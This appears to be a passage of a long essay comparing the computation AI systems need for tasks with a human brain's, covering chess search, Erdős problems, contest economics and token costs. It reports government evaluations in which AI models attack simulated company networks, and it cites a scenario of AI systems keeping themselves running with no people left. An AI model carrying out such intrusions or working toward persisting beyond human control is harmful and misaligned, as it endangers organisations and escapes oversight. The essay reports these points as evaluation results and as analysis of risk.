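Computer scientists picture the possible plans for a task as a tree that branches at every choice, and they call working through the branches "search". Proving a theorem, planning a delivery round and playing a board game can all be treated as search. A machine that had to examine every branch to do such work would need far more computing power than a brain has, or than anyone could build.

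### Looking ahead in chess

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Looking six half-moves ahead, or three turns for each player, means considering 35^6 positions, nearly two billion. A thousand times as much computation lets a program look only a little further:

extra half-moves = log(1,000) ÷ log(35) = 1.9

A program can skip much of this tree without changing its answer. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then considers another that lets the opponent win a queen. Once it finds the reply that wins the queen, it can reject the move without examining the other 34 replies, because one strong reply is enough to make the move bad. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, works best if the program looks at the strongest moves first. It then searches roughly 35^(d/2) positions instead of 35^d, and a thousand times as much computation lets it search 3.9 half-moves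 deeper.

Even with ideal pruning, a chess game of 80 half-moves would leave about 6 × 10^61 positions to examine. Programs therefore stop searching early and estimate who is winning. Their strength depends on how far ahead they look and how well they can tell good moves and positions from bad ones without looking further. Alan Turing wrote a chess procedure before any computer could run it, so a person had to carry it out by hand. It looked only two moves ahead and took 15 to 30 minutes a move, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022).

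Thompson and his co-authors measured how performance improved with more computation. For games they used Elo ratings, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power behind chess programs grew by a factor of 10^8. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 points in Go. They found the same pattern in weather forecasting, where ten times as much computation made three-day forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate.

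If each tenfold increase in computation adds 242 rating points, a chess program 500 points below the world champion would need about 116 times as much computation to catch up by search alone. But programs improved during the same years that computers got faster, so a correlation over those years can't cleanly separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, but experiments running newer programs with less computation suggest that better programs contributed more than this figure implies.

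### Deep Blue and Moravec's estimate

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. It used 480 chips built for chess to examine about 200 million positions a second. Moravec used the result to support his estimate that a brain's computing power is 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He rated Deep Blue as equivalent to an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of only 1/30, which would make the two players about equal in useful computing power as well as in skill.

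The argument is circular because 1/30 is the efficiency that makes the figures agree, and Moravec had no separate measurement of it. If Kasparov's efficiency had been 1/3,000, the same match would have implied a brain a hundred times as powerful.

A later experiment, reported in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program that used no neural network. The experimenter limited how many positions it could examine, then used old benchmarks to work out which computers could have examined that many. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a desktop PC from 1994. Applied to this program, Moravec's reasoning would put the brain at only about 2,000 MIPS, nearly 50,000 times less than his estimate.

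The experimenter did not run the program on a 1994 PC and let it use a modern computer's memory, so the result may overstate what the old machine could do. Even a large error would make little difference to the comparison with Deep Blue, which had over 40,000 times as much computing power by Moravec's measure. The reduction in computing power was smaller relative to older programs written for PCs, at two to three orders of magnitude. Most of that improvement had to come from better evaluation of positions and better selection of branches to skip, since the rules of chess had not changed.

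### Judgement in place of search

Chess programs can also learn how to evaluate positions and moves. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who is winning and which moves are worth searching, and its search mostly follows those moves. AlphaZero won a match against Stockfish without losing a game, even though it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

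However, examining fewer positions doesn't necessarily take less computation. AlphaZero used up to about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, based on the earlier estimate of up to 6.4 × 10^9 FLOP per position. That is half our reference figure for the brain. AlphaZero was far stronger than any person, so it used more computation than human-level chess requires.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) provides a better test of how little computing power is enough. Braun trained a much smaller network from scratch in two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs, then played it against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search. The network has 6.32 million parameters, so by the same method, evaluating one position takes about 8 × 10^8 FLOP.

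| Searches per move | Rating | Approximate FLOP per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | 8 × 10^8 |
| 100 | 2,456 | 8 × 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 8 × 10^11 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 8 × 10^12 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 8 × 10^13 |

Going from 100 searches a move to 1,000 adds 469 points, but the next two tenfold increases add only 189 and 137. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Braun's ratings come from games against a computer, so they are not strictly comparable with Carlsen's, but they suggest that about 1,000 searches a move are enough to play at that level. Doing 1,000 searches in three minutes, a typical allowance for a tournament move, takes 4.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s. This is within the range given earlier for a honey bee, which supports Christiano's comparison with insects. A person's brain budget for the same three minutes is 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP, more than 200,000 times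 what the searches use.

A network can play chess well without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes one with 270 million parameters that learned from 15 billion of Stockfish's evaluations, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days to produce. In fast online games against people, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. But *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same network at about 2,505 against Stockfish, so whether it plays at grandmaster level depends on the opponent.

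Improving a network's judgement can strengthen a chess program as much as a large increase in search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) redesigned the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The redesign added more than 100 points, and Leela later beat Stockfish in major tournaments. If extra search helped Leela as little as it helped Braun's program at the top of its range, Leela would have needed more than five times the computation to gain 100 points that way.

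Learned judgement needs a minimum amount of computation to run. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow PC, and that some older machines may be unable to run a neural network like Leela's.

### Paying for judgement in advance

A program that learns its judgement must first be trained, so some of the search may simply happen earlier, during training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then varied how much each one searched while playing. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one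 position.

Training a program more so that it needs less computation per move saves computation overall if the program plays enough moves. Suppose training takes 10^17 FLOP and each move takes 1.5 × 10^12. Ten times as much training adds 9 × 10^17 FLOP and cuts each move to 10^11, so total computation is lower after about 640,000 moves. That is far more moves than one player would make in a lifetime, but a program with millions of users would easily reach that number.

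The brain budget doesn't count earlier learning, so a developer can also get a program under that budget by moving computation from search into training, even if total computation rises.

We don't know how well Jones's exchange rate applies elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar relation between training compute and rating in Connect Four and Pentago. But those are also board games with fixed rules, and a program can practice them without limit by playing against itself, which isn't possible for work such as handling contract disputes.

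### Language models that search

A language model can search by writing out a long chain of reasoning, in which it tries ideas and drops them, or by producing many separate answers. Its judgement makes an enormous difference to how many attempts it needs. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If the chance at each step rises to 90%, it needs only about eight:

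0.5^20 ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

0.9^20 ≈ 1 in 8

Epoch AI tested how many problems the models of 2025 could solve with repeated attempts at FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the set 32 times and concluded that another 100 runs would not solve many more problems. Epoch AI also pooled these runs with all those it had from other models, and estimated that the combined share of problems solved would level off below 70%. Newer models have since scored far higher, so better models solved problems that the older ones were unlikely to solve with more attempts.

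Language models have taken a long time to become good at reasoning about chess, even though they write at length before each move. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported no known language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. In October, *CHSM8* reported a strong rating of 2,354 for QUEEN, a model that reasons this way, but Braun's small network exceeds that rating with 100 searches.

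*CHSM8* also compares search with judgement in recent chess networks. One of them, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from searching but took 30 times as long per move. Two of *CHSM8*'s own models, trained on stronger games or more of them, finished about 50 to 70 points ahead without searching, even when ChessLFM searched.

### Naam's argument and Gwern's replies

The writer Ramez Naam argues that exponentially growing difficulty limits what AI can do in general. He observes that computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. He expects the same of designing intelligence. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design an AI only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or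 about 70% as intelligent as itself.

Naam was arguing against the idea that AI might improve itself explosively, and he did not claim that matching a person takes more than a brain's computing power. But his reasoning could be used to support that claim, so the replies by the pseudonymous writer Gwern in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* are relevant here. Gwern points out that an AI could always equal itself by making a copy, which makes the 70% figure hard to interpret. His main objection is that results about a problem's complexity usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, and people and machines seldom need exact answers or have to solve the worst cases.

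One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow 6 × 10^16 different round trips, and 60 allow about 7 × 10^79. Yet most real maps are much easier than the worst case, and programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. Larger maps can be solved approximately. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, a difference a delivery company would rarely notice.

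Gwern also argues that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as faster chips and better-written code, which can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude. The benefit depends on how fast the work grows. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, a thousandfold speedup lets a program handle a problem about 32 times as large. If the work doubles with each added item, the same speedup lets it handle only about ten more items. Gwern's argument is therefore a strong reply to Naam's example, in which difficulty grows with the square of the problem's size, but a weak one when growth is exponential.

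He also replies that a powerful AI could obtain more computers. This may answer Naam, but it doesn't support the brain ceiling, because a machine that succeeds by using a thousand brains' worth of computing power exceeds the practical bound.

His most useful reply for ordinary jobs may be that people can change the problem. If a warehouse robot can't find its way around as well as a worker, it can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. It then has fewer possibilities to search, and the warehouse still ships the same parcels.

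### What exponential growth does to the bound

People also solve intractable problems only approximately. A driver who spends ten minutes putting 60 deliveries in order can use at most 6 × 10^17 FLOP of brain computation, so she can't be comparing all 10^79 routes. She groups nearby streets, avoids crossing the river twice and settles for a route that gets her home on time. Her brain finds a route of that quality with that much computation, so some program could too. Exponential growth in search therefore can't push the computing power needed in principle above the brain's for any task that a person actually does.

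In Hex, perfect play and human-level play are very different standards. Jones found that perfect play took seven times as much training compute with each one-row increase in board size. Training for a 9 × 9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, a 19 × 19 board would take the same card about 100,000 years. But people don't play perfectly on large boards, and by 2020 computers had surpassed them there without playing perfectly either.

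Exponential growth can still make a program exceed the practical bound when it uses search to make up for poor judgement. In chess, looking four half-moves further to reach the same decision multiplies the work by about 1,200 with ideal pruning and by 1.5 million with none. Either increase would put a program that started with a hundredth of a brain's computation over the bound. In the proof example, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 50% at each step raised the number of attempts by a factor of more than 100,000. A small gap in judgement can therefore greatly increase the computation needed if the task has many steps and the program gets no early sign that it has gone wrong.

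This is a particular worry when there are few examples to learn from. A program for playing Hex can generate millions of practice games, but an engineer investigating a new kind of bridge failure may have only a handful of earlier cases. She can tell which explanations are worth pursuing, and a program that can't may have to test them all.

The bound also doesn't apply to tasks beyond human ability. No person working alone can find the shortest route through 85,900 cities or play chess perfectly. If a program needs more computing power than a brain to do either, that doesn't show that it needs more to match a person.

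### Discoveries are the work of many brains

Scientific discoveries need separate treatment because the person who succeeds may be one of many who tried. If a thousand mathematicians each spend 160 hours on a problem, their brains together use:

1,000 people × 160 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP

If all thousand fail, nobody has shown that a brain can solve the problem in any amount of time, so the in-principle bound does not apply to it. If one succeeds, her 160 hours of work show that a solution was possible within 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP. But nobody could have picked her out beforehand, so the total for all thousand is a fairer measure of the computation it took to find a solution.

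Epoch AI has measured the cost of such attempts by machines. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Most had received considerable attention over several decades, and he judged that solving any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

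An early version of GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, solved two of the 68. It proved one for $247 and disproved the other for $218. The other four models solved none. The test software counted Astra's spending at about half its real price, so the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. One attempt succeeded after passing the official limit, at $405, by disproving a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", about how tightly one can pack whole numbers if every group of them must have a different sum. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three.

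Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000:

| Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 74, disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126, proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
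| Problem 548, proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571, proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra's successes were concentrated in a few problems. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time it finished an attempt, but 172 attempts at other conjectures failed. More attempts helped with problems 548 and 571, which suggests that search has some value here. For most of the list, though, Astra seems to have needed an idea that it could not find in two to five attempts.

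The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 altogether, so roughly 98% of the money was spent on failed attempts. The cheapest successful attempts at Epoch's five problems cost about $1,600 in total, and somebody who saw only that figure would underestimate the cost of the search by a factor of more than 100. This matters when companies announce what a discovery cost. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find ten new results would cost roughly $2,000, but it is unclear whether this includes failed attempts.

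At Barnett's 2023 price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $220,000 buys roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 12 working years of one brain. A thousand mathematicians spending a month on just one of these problems would use more than six times as much computation. The true FLOP figure for $220,000 could easily be ten times higher or lower, because computing prices have changed and customers pay more than the computation costs.

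On this evidence, AI has solved some problems with less computation than people had already spent on them without success. But these problems may have been unusually easy for their reputation. The disproof of problem 74 uses only elementary methods, and Bloom warns that some famous problems could be solved with an overlooked small change to an existing method. Having to write proofs in Lean, though, made the task harder. When an AI solved another of Erdős's problems in May 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

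The list has shrunk quickly since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, shows 17 of the 68 solved by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The other 51 still have no human solution from which to calculate how much computing a brain would need to solve them.

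## When competition raises the standard of good work

A lawsuit becomes harder to win when the other side prepares better, whereas a mathematical conjecture doesn't become harder to prove when more people attempt it. If both sides use AI, a system that matches today's good lawyers could lose most of its cases to opponents who use more computation. Clients would then have little use for it, even though it did human-level work with no more computing power than a human brain.

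Payroll work, by contrast, has a fixed standard. A payroll is correct when every employee gets the right pay and the tax office gets the right deductions, and nobody benefits from a payroll better than that. Many other kinds of work have a relative standard, as litigation does. A trader has to spot a mispriced share before other traders do, an advertisement has to draw attention away from other advertisements, and a company's computer security has to withstand whoever is trying to break in.

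Payroll firms compete too, but mostly on price. Customers won't pay extra for anything beyond a correct payroll, so a firm can gain by using less computation to produce one. Competition increases the computation used only where someone rewards better results.

At 1,000 searches a move, Braun's small chess network plays at about the level of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history. At 10,000 searches a move, it is rated 189 points higher, so the Carlsen-level version would score only about 25% in a match against it.

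### A contest for a million dollars

Economists have a simple model of this situation, called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock. Two rivals compete for a prize worth V. One spends x, the other spends y, and neither gets the money back. The first rival's chance of winning is:

chance of winning = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects who wins. If r is 1, a rival who spends twice as much as the other will win two times in three. If r is 2, the same rival will win four times in five, and if r is close to 0, only slightly more than half the time.

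Each rival keeps spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. When both spend the same amount x, another dollar raises the chance of winning by r/(4x), which is worth rV/(4x). They stop when this equals one dollar:

each rival's spending = r × V ÷ 4

The formula works up to r = 2, where the two rivals together spend the entire prize. For higher values of r, *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that no pair of fixed budgets is stable, because at least one rival would always do better by changing its budget. In the extreme case, the higher spender always wins. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) notes that such competition reduces the rivals' expected profit to zero.

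Suppose two sides are fighting a lawsuit over $1 million and r is 1. Each side spends $250,000. If a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, our reference figure for a brain, costs $2 an hour, this buys 125,000 hours of computation, or about 62 years of one brain's work at 2,000 hours a year. The amount depends on the size of the prize, not on how long a lawyer would need for the case.

The $2 price is about what it cost to rent an Nvidia H100 in January 2026. An H100 can reach 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in its fastest mode, but performs about 10^15 with the 16-bit numbers that developers often use. Rents have since risen. One-year contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports prices close to $3 in August. At $3, each side could afford about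 83,000 hours, or 42 work-years. Programs also rarely use a chip's full speed, so each side would get less useful computation than these hours and speeds imply.

The model also shows what happens as rivals switch from people to machines. Suppose lawyers cost $100 an hour, machines cost $2, and an hour of either contributes equally to the case:

| Who competes | Each side's spending | Hours of work bought | First side's chance of winning |
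|---|---|---|---|
| People against people | $250,000 | 2,500 each | 50% |
| People against machines | $19,000 | 190 and 9,600 | 2% |
| Machines against machines | $250,000 | 125,000 each | 50% |

When only one side in a lawsuit has machines, the other has so little chance of winning that it spends almost nothing, and the side with machines does not need to spend much either. Once both have them, each uses 50 times as much processing as a team of people did and still wins only half the time. If the price of a chip-hour halved, a payroll firm would spend half as much on computation, but the two sides in the lawsuit would spend the same amount and buy twice as many hours.

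These figures depend heavily on r, and chess gives some idea of how large it might be. If each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed number of rating points, the standard rating formula has exactly the form of a Tullock contest, with:

r = rating points gained per tenfold increase ÷ 400

For Braun's program, r is about 1.2 between 100 and 1,000 searches a move, 0.5 between 1,000 and 10,000, and 0.3 between 10,000 and 100,000. These diminishing returns to search lower the spending considerably. If r is 0.3, each side in the lawsuit would spend about $86,000, which still buys 21 work-years of a brain's processing at $2 an hour. Nobody has measured r for lawsuits, and it could be much lower if the outcome depends mostly on the facts of the case.

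Adding rivals increases the total spent. According to a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), N equal rivals together spend (N − 1)/N of the prize when r is 1. Two rivals spend half of the prize and ten spend 90%, though each of the ten spends only $90,000. The total also depends on the order of moves. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that five to ten rivals acting in turn are enough to use up nearly the whole prize.

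Contests with several rounds often consume less. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a discouragement effect in contests such as a best-of-seven series, which keeps total spending below the value of the prize. In a lawsuit with many hearings, the side that loses the early ones may similarly decide to settle.

### Simulated attacks with larger budgets

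The best evidence on how much extra computation helps in a competitive field comes from computer security. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. It limits how many tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each attempt can use. Taking over one simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

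In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulation, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a smaller limit would have shown no successes.

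An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success and ten give 97%.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern in shorter tasks that test single skills. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is very little compared with an expert's wages.

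Larger token budgets also let models complete longer tasks. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models can complete tasks that would take an expert about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. The estimate rises to 14 hours with 50 million tokens.

More tokens don't help forever. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, but one of the other two, a newer version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. AISI also found that the average cost of a success on difficult tasks falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as models use more tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. At that point an attacker may do better to start again or choose another target.

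The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, few of the defensive tools that companies often use, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore measure how much computation helps against a target that doesn't respond, and we can't infer r from them for a real contest between an attacker and a defender.

A company that searches its systems for weaknesses on a small budget may miss some that an attacker with a large budget finds. When AISI ran several models against its own systems, every model found something worth fixing, and AISI expects they would find more with larger budgets.

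How much each side should spend depends on what both sides stand to gain or lose. Suppose an attacker could gain $100,000 from a break-in that would cost the company $1 million. In the Tullock model with r = 1, the attacker spends about $8,300, the company spends about $83,000, and the attack succeeds one time in eleven. If the attacker's potential gain doubled, the company would have to spend about $139,000, even though its potential loss hadn't changed.

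Some defences, however, only have to meet a fixed standard. Once a company repairs a weakness, attackers can't use it, no matter how many tokens they have. AISI advises organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access and keep good logs. These measures are cheap and don't need to grow every time attackers' budgets do, though somebody has to find each weakness before anyone can repair it.

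### Where more computation stops helping

Outside security, the gains from larger budgets vary a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues started from the budgets that earlier tests typically used and raised them. The last column of this table converts the gains to a common scale:

| Type of task | Increase in token budget | Average gain, percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
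| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench: work through a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions from many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

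The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models, and the TerminalBench figure extrapolates from a small increase. Even so, the difference between mathematics and medical conversations is large. If 600 times as many tokens barely improve medical advice, rival services have no reason to buy them, however much money is at stake. But the doctors who wrote the grading rules for HealthBench may not have anticipated everything that would make an answer better, so the scores could miss some improvements.

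AISI suggests that computation helps most where a system can check its own work, for example by running a program, and less where feedback is absent, late or unreliable. If so, the results from computer security may be a poor guide to other competitive work, such as law, where a judgment may take a year, or trading, where a month's profit may be due to luck.

The last part of a large budget may also still be better spent on people than on AI. In a note on measuring AI systems' abilities, METR (2026) says that for most tasks today, performance levels off sooner with extra spending on AI than on people. A firm in an expensive lawsuit might therefore buy a moderate amount of computation and spend the rest of its budget on lawyers.

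Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give a more general reason to expect a limit. Konrad Kording is the neuroscientist who helped run the microprocessor experiment described earlier, and Ioana Marinescu is a labour economist. They argue that producing almost anything takes both physical inputs and intelligence, and that more of one can't fully replace the other. A simple version of their model is:

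output = 2 ÷ (1/P + 1/I)

Here P is the physical input and I is the intelligence input. If both are 1, output is 1. Raising intelligence alone to 10 raises output to 1.8, and even unlimited intelligence can't raise it above 2. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. For example, better software can help a car factory waste less, but it can't make the machines run faster than is safe.

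Their evidence is mostly about people and earlier technology. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. Computers and communication technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even though computing power grew enormously. A study of Danish workers who used AI chatbots found time savings of only about 3%. These small savings fit saturation, but slow adoption or the limits of early chatbots could explain them equally well.

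They also report that research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year across the economy, while the number of researchers keeps rising. This supports their claim that returns diminish. It also shows that spending can keep growing as returns shrink, perhaps because no firm can risk letting its rivals get ahead.

In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording imagines a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely intelligent. The player would still miss some balls, because muscles can move only so fast. But a team doesn't need to hit every ball to win. If two teams are evenly matched and close to the limits of the human body, a small improvement may decide a season. Saturation limits how well a team can play, but the last small gains may still be worth paying for if the prize is large enough.

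When physical limits prevent more computation from improving performance, rivals may compete to push back the limits themselves. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New Jersey that cut the round-trip time for a trading signal from about 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable reportedly cost $300 million. Some contests also have rules that cap how much effort is useful, such as time limits in chess or a court's limit on the length of a written argument.

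A reader of Kording's essay objected that if robots are limited mainly by the intelligence that controls them, better AI would also increase the supply of physical work, and output would level off much later.

### Capabilities that matter whatever rivals have

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says that some capabilities, such as being able to create a pandemic, matter in absolute terms. Whether they do depends on what the leading developers would do. He argues that their lead protects people only if they use it for that purpose. They might not try, they might fail to coordinate, or defence might be inherently harder than attack.

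Byrnes compares this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter microbes in ways that can make them more dangerous. The world has many intelligent people and powerful institutions, but it has failed to ban this research. He says that most of them aren't working on the problem, a few have tried and failed, and a few are making it worse.

Byrnes's second example involves no rival. He asks whether AI systems could keep themselves running if there were no people left, and imagines starting with one server, one solar cell and one robot that builds more robots from salvaged car parts. This is conceivable if a small amount of hardware can control each robot, but not if every robot needs a data centre with 10,000 powerful chips.

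For questions like these, the brain's computing power is still the relevant figure. Security also involves absolute levels of capability. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and a bank's better defences don't protect a small firm that can't afford them.

### How much work has a relative standard

None of this refutes the in-principle bound, which still holds for human-level work. "Write an argument as good as this lawyer would write in a week" is a task in Carlsmith's sense, and some program could do it with no more computing power than the lawyer's brain. "Win the case" is not such a task, because whether an argument wins depends partly on the opponent. In the $1 million lawsuit, each side buys 125,000 hours of computation to produce better work than a person could do alone, so human-level work is no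 longer enough to win.

A system limited to a brain's worth of processing cannot always compete with rivals that use more, even if it can do the work. This is already true of people. Large lawsuits employ dozens of lawyers, although a single lawyer's brain is enough to practise law. AI could extend this to smaller contests, because an hour of a brain's worth of processing now costs a few dollars.

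It is hard to estimate how much of the economy this affects. Kording and Marinescu note that 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, and suggest from this that a large share of tasks need no physical presence. But this figure doesn't measure the share of relative-standard work, because payroll clerks and traders can both work from home, and only the traders have to beat rivals. Occupational statistics don't measure it either, because they record what people do, not whether their work has to be better than a rival's.

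Many jobs include both kinds of work. A programmer may maintain a billing system, which only needs to be correct, and also improve a shopping site, which has to compete for customers. A tax adviser may file ordinary returns and also dispute a large assessment. If the tax office starts using more computation, she has a reason to buy more for the dispute, but the returns need no more than before.

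## What current AI systems spend on a task, compared with a brain

We can check whether existing AI systems stay within the brain budget on work with a fixed standard, such as the tax adviser's ordinary returns. To do this, we need to know how much computation a system does for each token, how many tokens it processes and how often it succeeds. Developers of the best-known systems publish only some of these figures, so many of the results are wide ranges.

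### From tokens to brain-hours

To process a token, which is about three quarters of an English word, a language model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter it uses takes one multiplication and one addition. Models with the mixture-of-experts design described earlier use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. Engineers call these the active parameters, and they give a simple rule:

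FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in November 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Each token therefore takes about 1.04 × 10^11 FLOP. At our reference figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain's budget for one hour is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so the break-even point is:

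3.6 × 10^18 ÷ (1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 35 million tokens

The model can process 35 million tokens, or about 26 million words, for each hour a person would have worked before it uses more computation than the person's brain would have. If a brain performs the equivalent of only 10^13 FLOP/s, this limit falls to 350,000 tokens, and at 10^17 FLOP/s it rises to 3.5 billion.

Failed attempts use computation too, so the full calculation is:

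share of the brain budget = (FLOP per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ (success rate × brain budget)

If Mistral Large 4 uses 2 million tokens per attempt on an hour's bookkeeping and gets it right half the time, it needs two attempts on average, or 4 million tokens, which is about 12% of the budget. This assumes that somebody can easily tell a good result from a bad one, and that the model doesn't fail at the same tasks every time.

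The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model weighs each new token against the earlier ones. In a network with GPT-3's dimensions, attention takes about 4.7 million FLOP for each earlier token, so it would double the computation per token once the text reached about 74,000 tokens. GPT-3 accepted only about 2,000 tokens, but Mistral Large 4 accepts a million. Newer designs reduce the computation attention needs, so for a current model the doubling may happen only with much longer texts.

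Reused input can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of computation. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, usually resends the model the whole record of its work at each step. The provider can store, or cache, the results of processing the earlier part and process only the new part. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that 90% to 94% of the tokens in a set of coding tasks were cached input. Counting every token as new would have overstated the computation by a factor of 10 to 18.

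The rule also counts only the arithmetic that chips perform, which is often much less than they could perform. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running language models reach 5% to 30% of their full speed, partly because of the memory limits described earlier. At 10%, a company needs ten chips to do the arithmetic that one could do at full speed. This makes the work more expensive but doesn't change how many operations the task takes.

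### Work done with less than a brain

METR has compared people and AI models on the same software tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has not published the model's size. Epoch AI guesses that it has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, which gives:

low: 10^5 tokens × 10^11 FLOP = 10^16 FLOP, or 0.3% of the brain budget

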